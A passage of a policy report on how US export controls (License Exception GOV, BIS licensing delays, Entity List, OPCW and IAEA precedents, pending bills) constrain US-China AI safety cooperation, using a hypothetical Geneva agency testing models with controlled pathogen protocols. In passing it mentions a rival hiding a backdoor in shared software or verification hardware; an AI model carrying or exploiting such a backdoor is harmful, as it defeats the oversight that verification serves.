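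BIS has determined that NASA's Space Act agreements meet those two conditions. Section 740.11 contains no such finding for the AI dialogue with China. Officials have a good argument that the dialogue qualifies, because the President controls diplomacy, and BIS could remove the doubt with a one-sentence finding.

The US government part of licence exception GOV is unusually broad. Under BIS's *License Exceptions* as of December 2025, it was one of the few exceptions that still covered advanced AI chips going to China. It also covers anything BIS puts in the temporary 0Y521 series. But it does not override other laws, and BIS can withdraw it without notice. It also can't be used for BAAI or Zhipu, whose listings allow no exceptions.

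#### Contractors

Contractors who give a federal agency scientific or technical support can use the same permission as its officials if they work in a government facility or under the direct supervision of a federal employee. A scientist on contract at a government testing centre would qualify, but an engineer from an American lab who joined the US delegation as an unpaid adviser would not, because she has no contract.

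A lab that exports from its own offices on the government's behalf faces stricter conditions. If the export is for a cooperative programme, the agreement must be in force or the arrangement in operation. The lab needs a contract with the agency and a written authorisation that specifies the items, the recipients and any limits. It cannot send anything that BIS controls because of chemical or biological weapons, so it cannot send the 20 pathogen protocols in the Geneva test.

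Two other clauses are looser. A lab may transfer technology, other than know-how for developing or producing certain military items, if its contract with a US agency provides for the transfer. It may also export items at the written request or directive of the Defense or Energy Department. Neither clause mentions biological weapons controls, so their wording might let a lab share material that the cooperative-programme clause excludes. A lab should ask BIS before relying on either.

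### Passing material through an official

Suppose a lab gives a Commerce Department official in Washington an unpublished method for building attack code, which is 4E001 technology, and asks her to pass it to Chinese officials. Giving it to her is not an export if she is American, but her passing it on is. Licence exception GOV does not cover that export, because the exception is unavailable when an agency acts as a "transmittal agent" for someone outside the government, whether as a favour or to meet security requirements. Without a licence, the official would be making an unlawful export and the lab would have helped to cause it.

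However, the same file may lawfully go to the same Chinese official if the agency asked for the method for its own work, checked it, and decided for itself to share it, and if the exchange belongs to a programme that GOV covers.

Section 740.11 does not specify how much the agency must do to be more than a courier for the lab. The lab should keep the agency's written request and let the officials choose the recipient and write the covering message. The lab would look much more like the real sender if the official brought back a reply addressed to it.

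### What the two governments have agreed to exchange

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety but announced few details (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

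Trump and Xi agreed in Washington later that month to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for incidents. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that these arrangements include no way to verify or enforce them. They also left basic questions open. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

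Bessent gave the most specific promise on 10 November. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit of Pacific economies, added little detail. China's account promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and the United States had not yet published an account. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*, Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans must take part in important military decisions involving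 AI. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), so a treaty giving American officials wider powers to share looks unlikely soon. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Which exchanges need permission

Most of what the governments have announced needs no export permission, because it is discussion of policy or general practice. Permission may be needed when one side asks how something works. The table assumes that the recipient is an ordinary Chinese civilian ministry and that the official's exchange belongs to a programme GOV covers.

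| What goes to China | If a lab sends it | If a US official sends it |
|---|---|---|
| An alert with the time, place and apparent cause of an incident | No licence | No licence, but the alert must not be classified |
| General advice on testing, or a published test method | No licence | No licence |
| An unpublished EAR99 test method | No licence | No licence, but the official needs the lab's consent if the method is the lab's secret |
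| An unpublished method for building attack code (4E001) | Licence, unless the ministry is helping to fix the weakness or respond to the incident | GOV |
| A view on human control of weapons | No licence | No licence |

These answers could change depending on who is at the Chinese end of the channel. If that person were a military-intelligence officer, an American lab could still tell him that an AI agent had attacked a power station, but it would need a licence to explain the agent's unpublished method, even if the method was EAR99.

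Labs may have no place on the channel. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who regards the private sector as a missing element. If so, officials would have to get the technical facts from a company before they could warn anyone, and would need its consent quickly. A lab could save time by agreeing beforehand which facts the government may pass on.

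Information that China shares with the United States needs no US export licence. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that talking to Chinese officials helps Washington see where China's AI is going. American officials can get that benefit even if they keep their own answers general.

### The science agreement

The United States and China have had an agreement on scientific cooperation since 1979. In December 2024, they amended it and extended it for five years. The State Department said the new version covers only basic research and does not help develop "critical and emerging technologies".

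The US government's 2024 list of those technologies includes AI, and specifically names methods for assessing AI systems and technologies for making them safer. Joint testing of advanced models would therefore be hard to fit under the agreement, though officials might use the agreement for basic mathematics with some bearing on AI. The agreement does not forbid AI talks elsewhere, so the 2026 dialogue can go ahead without it. It also does not replace an export licence for a scientist who wants to share controlled technology.

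### Applying for a licence

A lab that needs a licence applies to BIS online. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the law forbids BIS to charge for considering an application. The lab identifies the item, its control number, the recipient and the intended use. If it wants to show technology to a foreign employee, it also describes the employee's job and background, and explains how it will keep the employee away from other controlled material.

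If a licence application covers goods on the control list worth more than $50,000, the American exporter must ask the Chinese importer to get a statement about the end user from China's commerce ministry. If the ministry disliked the project, it could hold up the application by delaying the statement rather than refusing it.

BIS has nine days for its initial review of a licence application, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. It can then refer the application to the Defense, Energy and State departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee and, if necessary, to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy. BIS must decide the application or refer it to the President within 90 days, though those 90 days exclude a few kinds of delay, such as time spent waiting for the applicant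 to answer a question.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally approves exports of civilian items to civilian users in China, but presumes it will refuse applications connected with weapons or military intelligence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* reports that BIS approved 17,801 applications for exports to China in the five years to September 2022. The department's inspector general checked 76 of them and found none that BIS should have refused under the rules.

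Licences for listed institutes are much harder to get. BIS granted only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. We can't calculate a refusal rate without the number of applications, but the low total suggests that an American lab should not plan a project around a licence for BAAI.

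### How long a licence takes

The average time to process a licence application rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025, according to a July letter from the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) to BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler. In a report to Congress, BIS described its licensing in 2025 as expeditious. It processed about 30,500 applications that year, compared with 37,943 in fiscal 2023.

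An average of 62 days is still within the 90-day legal limit, but many exporters report much longer waits. CSIS surveyed 31 American technology firms between January and March 2026, and 56% of those that answered the question reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Only 22% reported averages within the limit. Several firms also complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports.

| Applications | Period | Typical time | Source |
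|---|---|---|---|
| All applications that BIS processed | 2023 | 38 days on average | Senate Banking Committee |
| All applications that BIS processed | 2025 | 62 days on average | Senate Banking Committee |
| Firms for which China is not a main market (7 firms) | Survey in early 2026 | 135 days (median) | CSIS |
| Firms for which China is a main market (20 firms) | Survey in early 2026 | 210 days (median) | CSIS |

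The official average and the survey can both be right. The average covers only applications that BIS has finished, so an application that has waited a year without an answer does not raise it. The survey may overstate typical waits, because CSIS reached the firms through trade associations that want faster licensing, about two-thirds of the firms are in the chip industry, and those with bad experiences had more reason to reply. A safety lab asking about a test method might wait less than a company selling factory equipment, but it should not count on the official average.

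The backlog has lasted more than a year. In August 2025 thousands of applications were waiting, and an American official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). A year later, the head of the US-China Business Council told NPR that some of its members' cases had waited more than a year. In the council's survey, *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), only 30% of respondents thought BIS largely or moderately kept to its procedures and timelines.

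One cause seems to be Kessler himself. According to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), three current and former BIS employees told NPR anonymously that he personally screens every application for fear of making a wrong decision. The July letter also cites the loss of about a fifth of the Commerce Department's staff as a cause. Firms in the CSIS survey suspected instead that BIS was holding applications for China at the final stage until its leaders settled their policy. If so, hiring more licensing officers would not help much.

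The 90-day limit gives an applicant little protection, because an application is not automatically approved when the limit expires. In April 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill that would direct BIS to decide within 90 days and would add reporting requirements (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

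### Conditions, refusal and appeal

BIS usually attaches conditions to a licence. For sensitive technology it often expects a technology control plan, which explains who may see the files, where the lab keeps them and how it will stop anyone else from opening them. A plan for the pathogen protocols might allow one named evaluator to read them on an offline computer, with a colleague present, but not to copy them. A licence normally lasts four years and covers only the people, material and purpose in the application.

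If BIS intends to refuse an application, it tells the applicant why and allows 20 days for a reply. After a final refusal, the lab has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who heads BIS, currently Kessler, who may have made the original decision himself. A lab cannot appeal while its application is still pending. The 2018 Act excludes most of the ordinary grounds for challenging an agency in court, but a judge could still hear a claim that BIS had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers.

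BIS used to deny few licence applications. In fiscal 2023 it denied 2% and approved 85%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* and Malay Mail. It presumably returned the other 13% or so without a decision, as it does when an application is incomplete or the exporter needs no licence.

### The Geneva test, shared in two ways

Suppose first that the American lab shares its biology test directly with the Geneva team. It can immediately send everything except the 20 pathogen protocols, though the BAAI researcher may not be allowed to read all of it. The lab needs a licence to send the protocols. Its application should name the agency's Chinese employee, because a licence that doesn't mention her might forbid the agency from showing her the file.

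If the lab applied on 1 February 2027, the other departments' recommendations would be due by about 12 March and the legal deadline would fall on 2 May. If the licence took the 210 days that exporters to China reported, the answer would come on 30 August. The model might be out of date by then, since Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and its successor in September. The lab would do better to apply for a licence for the test set before it had a model ready to test.

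Suppose the US government shares its own test results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests the model in Washington, writes a report, and sends an official to Geneva with the results. She needs the lab's consent to share anything confidential and a check that the report is not classified. She doesn't need an export licence for the scores or the EAR99 questions. If the work is part of an authorised US programme with the agency, License Exception GOV also covers the more sensitive parts. Sharing the results this way could take days instead of months.

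The wording of GOV would even allow the official to take the 20 protocols, because its clause for officials, unlike its clause for cooperative programmes, does not exclude biological items. Her superiors would probably refuse to let her, since the agency can learn how dangerous the model is from its score. If the BAAI researcher still acts for BAAI, she would need a licence to give him unpublished technical material.

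The government route also lets US officials decide what the agency learns. They could leave out an embarrassing result, and the Chinese members would have no way to check. The agency could not use the officials' permission to forward the material to Beijing, because GOV does not count an international organisation as part of the US government, even if the United States is a member.

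## How an international agency could be exempted

US export law already makes exceptions for international agencies that include China. American companies can send equipment to the International Atomic Energy Agency without individual licences, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can see controlled technology inside American plants. An AI agency could ask for similar treatment, but these permissions differ considerably, and some would be of little use to it.

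### The nuclear agencies

Besides the US officials discussed in the previous section, Licence Exception GOV covers the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, the European nuclear body (first paragraph, as published in the eCFR). Both run safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

Under the paragraph, exporters may send goods and software for official safeguards use to the IAEA in Vienna, Toronto or Tokyo, and to Euratom in Luxembourg. Inspectors can then take a camera or a measuring program to any country, including China, as long as the agency keeps control of it and returns it when it is no longer needed.

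The permission does not cover technology. A manufacturer can use it to ship a radiation detector to Vienna, but not to explain the detector's controlled, unpublished design. Under a permission with the same wording, an AI agency could receive a program for launching test attacks, but not the 20 pathogen protocols in the Geneva test, because they are technology.

The exception does not exclude Chinese staff. Its only nationality limit is that people from countries the United States treats as supporters of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea, need BIS's permission to use certain computers made more powerful with equipment sent under the exception.

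A separate Energy Department rule, 10 CFR Part 810, controls unclassified nuclear technology and assistance. According to the department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*, the rule gives some activities a general authorisation and requires specific approval for others. FindLaw's *Generally authorized activities* says the general authorisation covers the activities of full-time IAEA employees and of people whose work for the IAEA is sponsored or approved by the State or Energy Department.

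The Department of Energy's *Generally Authorized Destinations* includes the IAEA in a list otherwise made up of countries. China is not on the list. An American engineer who takes an approved post at the IAEA in Vienna can therefore do that job under the general authorisation, but she would normally need specific approval to advise a Chinese power company.

The Energy Department's approach would suit researchers on loan from American labs, because the government approves the job once and the researcher doesn't need permission for each conversation.

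### The chemical-weapons agency

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) needed wider permission because its inspectors learn about a plant just by walking through it. License Exception GOV covers the equipment and software the OPCW uses in inspections, the technology for operating and repairing them, and controlled technology for training inspectors.

The exemption also covers controlled technology relating to an inspection site. An inspector may see it in the plant, hear about it from an engineer, or apply abroad what he learned in the United States. The text refers to "foreign nationals of the inspection team" and does not exclude Chinese nationals. A Chinese inspector can therefore receive technology that an American company would otherwise need a licence to show him.

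This partly solves the problem of the researcher who will remember what he read. A Chinese inspector can use his memory of an American plant when he inspects one in Germany. But the permission covers only official inspection work, so it wouldn't let him pass the same knowledge to a later employer in Beijing.

Another paragraph of GOV would not cover an AI agency with Chinese members. It covers "cooperating governments", mostly US partners, and civil international organisations made up only of such governments. BIS gives the United Nations and the World Bank as examples of organisations that do not qualify, because they also have members that are not cooperating governments.

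### An inspection of an American plant

Suppose a factory in Ohio uses 15 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient from which chemists can also make mustard gas. US regulations open a plant to inspection if it uses more than 10 tonnes of such a chemical in a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* sets out the inspection procedure.

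The OPCW must give the US government at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection. Within six hours of that notice, the plant should have its own written notice, with the inspectors' names and titles. BIS asks the plant for consent and seeks a warrant if the plant has not agreed within four hours of receiving the request.

The inspectors work for the OPCW, but BIS leads the inspection and escorts them throughout. They arrive at 9 a.m. on Wednesday and hear a briefing of up to three hours. They then have 96 hours to look at the equipment, interview staff, take photographs and samples, and read records going back to the start of the previous calendar year. If they ask to see another room, the BIS team leader decides whether the request is reasonable.

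The plant must not reveal technology covered by the State Department's arms regulations unless the US government authorises it. The inspection rules do not similarly exclude technology covered by the EAR, and License Exception GOV allows the inspectors to see it. A plant that consents to the inspection has to provide any other records the team needs, even if they contain trade secrets.

The rules also limit how the information may be used and shared. Analysts may test samples only for undeclared chemicals on the treaty's lists, unless the two sides agree otherwise after consulting the plant. GOV does not authorise the export of samples taken in the United States and requires strict protection of confidential business information. By noon on Monday, a week after the first notice, the inspectors must have discussed their preliminary findings with BIS and the plant. BIS later sends the plant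 the final report and gives it at least seven working days to comment.

Much of this would work for checking what an AI lab has declared about a training run. BIS could escort the inspectors, who would read the records of computing time in a room at the lab and take away only their conclusion. The lab and the agency could settle the details beforehand in a site agreement, as chemical plants and the OPCW often do through the US government.

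The approach used for chemical inspections would work less well for testing an AI model. Chemical inspectors mostly want to know whether a forbidden substance is present, and they can often find out without learning how the plant makes its products. AI evaluators want to know how capable a model is, and their tests may take weeks and produce dangerous information that did not exist before. An AI agency would therefore need rules for handling that information as well as for entering the building.

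### Six designs for an AI agency

The designs below range from rules the agency could adopt on its own to an act of Congress. The table applies them to the biology test, which has 380 public questions, 100 unpublished EAR99 questions and 20 controlled protocols.

| Design | What the Geneva team could use | Who would grant it | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published material only | The 380 public questions, open to all twelve members | Nobody needs to | BIS narrows the exclusion for published information |
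| Results without methods | The model's score on all 500 questions | The lab | The lab stops sharing, or BIS treats detailed results as technology |
| Separate teams by nationality | All 500 questions for the non-Chinese members, if BIS licenses the protocols; fewer for the Chinese members | The agency, and BIS for the protocols | BIS revokes the licence or sends the lab a letter |
| A named licence exception | All 500 questions for the agency's own staff, including Chinese staff | BIS, by a rule | BIS suspends it without notice |
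| An authorisation like the one for standards bodies | 480 questions for everyone, including the BAAI researcher | BIS, by a rule | BIS publishes another rule |
| A statute or treaty | Whatever the text allows | Congress and the President; a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate | Congress changes the law, or the United States leaves the treaty |

#### Published material only

The agency could start this way immediately. Its members could test models that anyone can download, including Chinese ones, and write their report for publication. The BAAI researcher could read everything the others read.

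This would exclude unreleased models and any weakness too dangerous to publish. Supporters could reply that open models are a good place to start, because a developer can't recall them once people have copies. That is a reasonable argument for a research network, but not for an agency whose job is to find dangers before a model's release.

#### Results without methods

The lab's American staff could run the whole test, including the 20 protocols, and report only the scores, but the lab could lie about the scores.

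The agency could check part of the result. Suppose the lab reports 61% on the 480 questions it can share, and the agency's own run gives 62%. That is some evidence that the lab tests honestly, whereas a 20-point gap would be a reason to distrust its other figures too. But a dishonest lab would cheat on the 20 questions that nobody else can see, so matching scores on the other 480 are weak evidence about those 20. This design is most useful when the countries already trust the lab somewhat, or when an independent American body runs the secret part of the test.

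#### Separate teams by nationality

One team could handle the controlled files while the Chinese members worked on the rest. This arrangement fits the law poorly, though American officials might like it because it is easy to explain. The Swiss members also need a licence for the protocols, and the BAAI researcher's main obstacle is his employer. Splitting the team by nationality would needlessly exclude the agency's Chinese employee and the US permanent resident from the controlled files.

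China would also object to paying for an agency that treated its citizens as suspects. The agency could reply that the arrangement would be mutual, since Chinese labs could keep secrets from the American members, but then neither country would see the other's most sensitive tests, and each would have to accept the other's word. Restricting access by employer and need to know, rather than by nationality, would exclude fewer people and be easier to defend.

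#### A named licence exception

BIS could add a paragraph to GOV that names the AI agency and lets it receive listed kinds of safety material for official testing. The OPCW paragraph would be the better model because it covers technology and what inspectors learn on a visit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change a license exception quickly. Its *Clarifications to the Export Administration Regulations for the Use of License Exceptions* (2017) changed License Exception GOV on the day of publication, although those changes only clarified existing practice. BIS can withdraw an exception just as fast, and under the eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* it can order a ship already at sea to unload the goods at its next port.

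In the July 2026 text, the IAEA and OPCW paragraphs can't be used to send advanced AI chips to China or to a Chinese-headquartered company elsewhere. A new paragraph for the AI agency would have the same limit unless BIS added it to the short list of exceptions that cover such chips. It also wouldn't cover a technique that BIS had put in the temporary 0Y521 series, unless the entry for that technique allowed it. The November 2026 rule on data centres permits no licence exceptions, so BIS would also have to amend it before the agency could use all 1,000 chips for a Chinese company's model.

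Security officials would worry that a standing exception lets material through without BIS reviewing each transfer. The agency's supporters could point out that the OPCW permission already lets Chinese inspectors learn controlled chemical technology at American plants. The comparison is partly fair, but BIS staff escort those inspectors, while the Geneva team would work in its own office. BIS could narrow the difference by requiring access logs and a right to visit, and by excluding the 20 protocols from the exception. The agency would then need a licence for the protocols but not for most of its routine work.

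#### An authorisation like the one for standards bodies

BIS could exempt low-level material for joint safety testing from the EAR, as it already does for standards work. The lab could then show the BAAI researcher the 100 EAR99 questions and the scoring key, but not the protocols.

BIS can suspend a licence exception without notice. This exemption would not be a licence exception, so BIS would have to publish a new rule to suspend it. That would give the international agency only a little more security, because a new rule can take effect the day it is published.

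The main difficulty is that BIS made its standards rule for work that leads to a public document, and a confidential test may never lead to one. The international agency could offer to publish its test procedures within, say, a year, while keeping the questions secret so that developers could not train their models on the answers. BIS might still refuse, but it would give up control only over EAR99 and similar material, which most Chinese universities can already receive without a licence.

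#### A statute or treaty

Congress could pass a statute giving the agency rights that BIS could not take away. Unlike the other designs, a statute could also deal with matters outside BIS's control, such as the State Department's arms regulations and the ban on the White House science office spending money on bilateral work with China.

Exempting an agency by treaty would probably take years. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2004), the US ratified that convention on 25 April 1997. Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and BIS was proposing new regulations for it in 2004. An AI treaty would also need the approval of a president who rejected global AI regulation in November 2026.

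Supporters could put a short exemption in the annual defence bill instead of seeking a treaty. This would be quicker, but the same bill is about to include new restrictions on China's access to chips, so lawmakers would be hostile to an exemption for a body with Chinese members. Even a treaty might leave gaps. American chemical plants still have to withhold technology controlled under the arms regulations from the OPCW's inspectors, almost 30 years after the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention.

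### Including a listed institute

A licence exception that only named the agency would not help the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), because the Bureau of Industry and Security allows almost no exceptions for organisations on its Entity List. An American lab would still need a licence to show a BAAI researcher a protocol if BAAI were a party to the exchange.

BIS could write an exemption for a listed institute's staff while they serve on an agency team, and limit it to EAR99 safety material. The rule on listed bodies already contains a similar clause, which expressly allows exporters to use licence exceptions to send certain missile-controlled items to listed Indian and Pakistani bodies to keep civil aviation safe.

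The aviation clause is an imperfect precedent because a replacement part for an airliner has a known use, while a test method can also help its recipient build a better model. But the clause shows that BIS will help a listed organisation when a failure there could kill people unconnected to the listing.

By contrast, GOV's paragraph on the International Space Station lets exporters send urgent parts to launch sites in Russia but forbids anyone on the Entity List to receive them. If BIS copied that wording for an AI agency, BAAI could not receive exports under the exemption, because it is on the Entity List.

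The other way is to remove BAAI from the list or narrow its entry. Either change needs a unanimous vote of the review committee. Removal would be simplest for the agency, but some departments might see it as withdrawing the allegation that BAAI worked for China's military. An explicit clause in the general rule would not affect the allegation, so it may be easier for them to accept.

The agency could avoid much of the problem by hiring its own inspectors, as the OPCW does. It would also need to check BIS's Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose details BIS has been unable to confirm. No licence exception is available if anyone in the transaction is on the list.

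### Bills against joint research

Some members of Congress want to forbid much of the cooperation that current rules allow. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the broadest bill on 29 January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), published by his office, quotes him as wanting to cut China off "from American ingenuity".

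A U.S. Senate bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, would make it an offence for Americans to do AI research in China or with a Chinese "entity of concern". That term includes the Chinese government and every university, research institution and company organised under Chinese law. The bill would also ban the transfer of information about AI research to or from these bodies, with no exception for published information, safety work or treaties.

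The bill would restrict the Geneva project much more than the Entity List does. An American who worked with the BAAI researcher would be collaborating with someone employed by an entity of concern. The lab could not receive a test question from BAAI, which it can now do freely. Replacing BAAI with Tsinghua University would not help. The agency's Chinese employee would be in a better position because she works for the agency, but the lab would be taking a risk if it knew that her reports went to the Chinese government.

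An organisation that broke the research ban could be fined up to $100 million and lose its federal contracts. An individual could be fined up to $1 million. The bill would also make the offence an "aggravated felony" under immigration law, for which the United States can deport a permanent resident. A BIS exemption would not protect anyone from these penalties, since a regulation can't override a statute.

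Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argue that the bill would harm American research. They point out that its definition of AI is broad enough to cover practically all software. They also report that 19% of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while 10% of Chinese ones have an American co-author, and infer that Americans seek out these partnerships more often. The two percentages count the same joint papers against different totals, so they don't quite support that inference, but they do show that a ban would affect a larger share of American papers than of Chinese ones.

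The paper says the bill is unlikely to pass without heavy changes, and so far that has been right. LegiScan's page on the Act (2025) lists one sponsor, no amendments and a referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to PolicyRisk, the bill had not moved beyond introduction by late August 2026.

A narrower bill, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, appeared in May 2026. It would bar institutions with federal research funding from doing joint research, co-writing papers, sharing data or exchanging staff with organisations on US restricted lists, according to LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Push Bill to Block China from Accessing American Research Funds* (2026). Its supporters argue that China uses academic partnerships to help its military.

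An American university on the Geneva team could then lose the freedom to write a paper with BAAI, even if every fact in the paper were public. Tsinghua would be affected only if it were on one of the lists. Unlike Hawley's bill, this one allows waivers for national security, scientific progress or public health, as long as Congress is told. A joint test for biological weapons risks would be a good candidate for a waiver, though a university might not want to tell Congress that it was working with a blacklisted institute.

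FastDemocracy's *HR 8901* (2026) shows that the House version went to the science committee on 19 May. The Senate version had gone to the homeland security committee on 14 May. AIP's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026) lists six Republican co-sponsors in the House and no Democrats. Like Hawley's bill, this one will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

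## How much safety work the rules prevent

An exemption for an international agency is worth the political effort only if export controls now prevent safety work that ought to happen. Some researchers believe they do. Others reply that the controls allow nearly all useful work, or that the work they prevent is too dangerous to share with a rival. The answer depends largely on the topic, because a shared form for reporting accidents reveals far less than a test of whether a model can design a pathogen.

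### Which topics reveal the most

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of safety research by the risks of working on them with a rival. The risks are that joint work could advance the world's most capable models, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

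| Area | Advances the best models | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as a shared definition of an AI incident | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification, such as checking how much computing a training run used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations, such as testing a model's hacking skill | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
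| Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

The paper rates protocols as the safest area for joint work because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification also rates well because the parties can agree beforehand on the one claim they will check. The paper compares it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. A rival that helps design the checking device could learn about the chip it sits on, or build in a flaw that lets the rival cheat later. Developing the device in the open and paying people to find flaws would reduce the risk of a planted flaw.

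A shared cluster is riskier because a partner could use the same chips to build something harmful. Evaluations are risky because testers try to get a model to perform as well as it can, and the techniques they use also work for everyone else. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

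These ratings are the authors' judgments, not measurements, and the paper leaves the benefits of cooperation for later research. The paper rates no area above moderate and does not advise against joint work on evaluations or infrastructure. Each area includes both safe and risky projects. A test for biased answers reveals very little, while a test of attacks on power stations could reveal how the stations work.

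The ranking also fits export law badly, because the rules can make one of the safer topics harder to work on than one of the riskier ones. Hardware verification, which ranks as safer, can involve unpublished processor designs that need a licence to be sent to Beijing. Most evaluation methods, which rank as riskier, are EAR99 and can be sent there without a licence unless the recipient is a listed institute. The ranking and the law do agree on protocols, which are among the safer topics and are easy to share because the standards exclusion covers much of the work.

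### What writers recommended in 2026

Nobody appears to have tested the ranking since, for example by asking American and Chinese experts to score the same real projects separately. But several people have recommended topics for the new dialogue between the two governments, and some of their recommendations differ from the ranking.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks that sharing ways to test for dangerous new abilities could be among the most valuable results of the talks. Such evaluations are one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder. Sheehan disagrees with them only partly, because he is weighing benefits that they set aside, and he would retreat to general approaches if technical detail proved too risky. Still, a government that chose topics only by how little they reveal might miss the ones that matter most.

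MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want to discuss sensitive subjects, including cyber threats and weapons-related misuse. They would limit discussion to technical best practices and exclude export controls and access to American models. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) was more cautious, suggesting that it might be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting. That agrees with the ranking on protocols but leaves little room for verification research.

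Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese centre for international security at Tsinghua University, instead proposes sorting the agenda by type of risk: misuse by people outside governments, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider effects on society. This helps the two sides find a shared interest, but it doesn't settle what a lab can safely disclose. Misuse by terrorists is an obvious shared worry, but a detailed exchange about it could also do the most damage.

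The widest agreement is in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. It describes research on managing AI's risks as often "an area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property, citing Bucknall and colleagues. It lists priorities in biology and hacking, but a published list of research problems is much easier to agree on than the private test sets needed to solve them.

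Huawei, which is on the Entity List, helped write a detailed research agenda with American labs, and the agenda is public. People who say the export rules block little can cite it, but it doesn't show that the same contributors would have been free to exchange their unpublished methods.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, locks that stop a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code. It shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union. *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines how such technology passes between rivals. Drawing on Ding's study, Bucknall and colleagues explain that both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive facts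 about the weapons.

But when China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared that the explanation would reveal too much about American warheads. By then designers had put the locks deep inside the weapon to make them hard to bypass, so describing a modern lock in detail would also mean describing part of the warhead. The Atomic Energy Act made those details secret, and the United States had no agreement with China that would let officials release them.

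The two countries did work together on less secret problems. Hecker (2026), who once directed the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the United States led in nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety when cooperation began, and that China was eager to learn. In the 1990s, American and Chinese laboratories worked on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, until 1999, when a congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs.

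In 2016 the US and Chinese governments opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since ended official engagement on the subject, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit (NTI 2026). Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

The Soviet Union fitted locks to its weapons, but it is hard to tell how much the general American explanations contributed, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to fear a disobedient officer. The centre near Beijing is a more tangible result, since it gave experts a place to meet after officials had stopped talking. RAND concludes that contact between specialists now may make cooperation possible later, when a particular danger becomes urgent.

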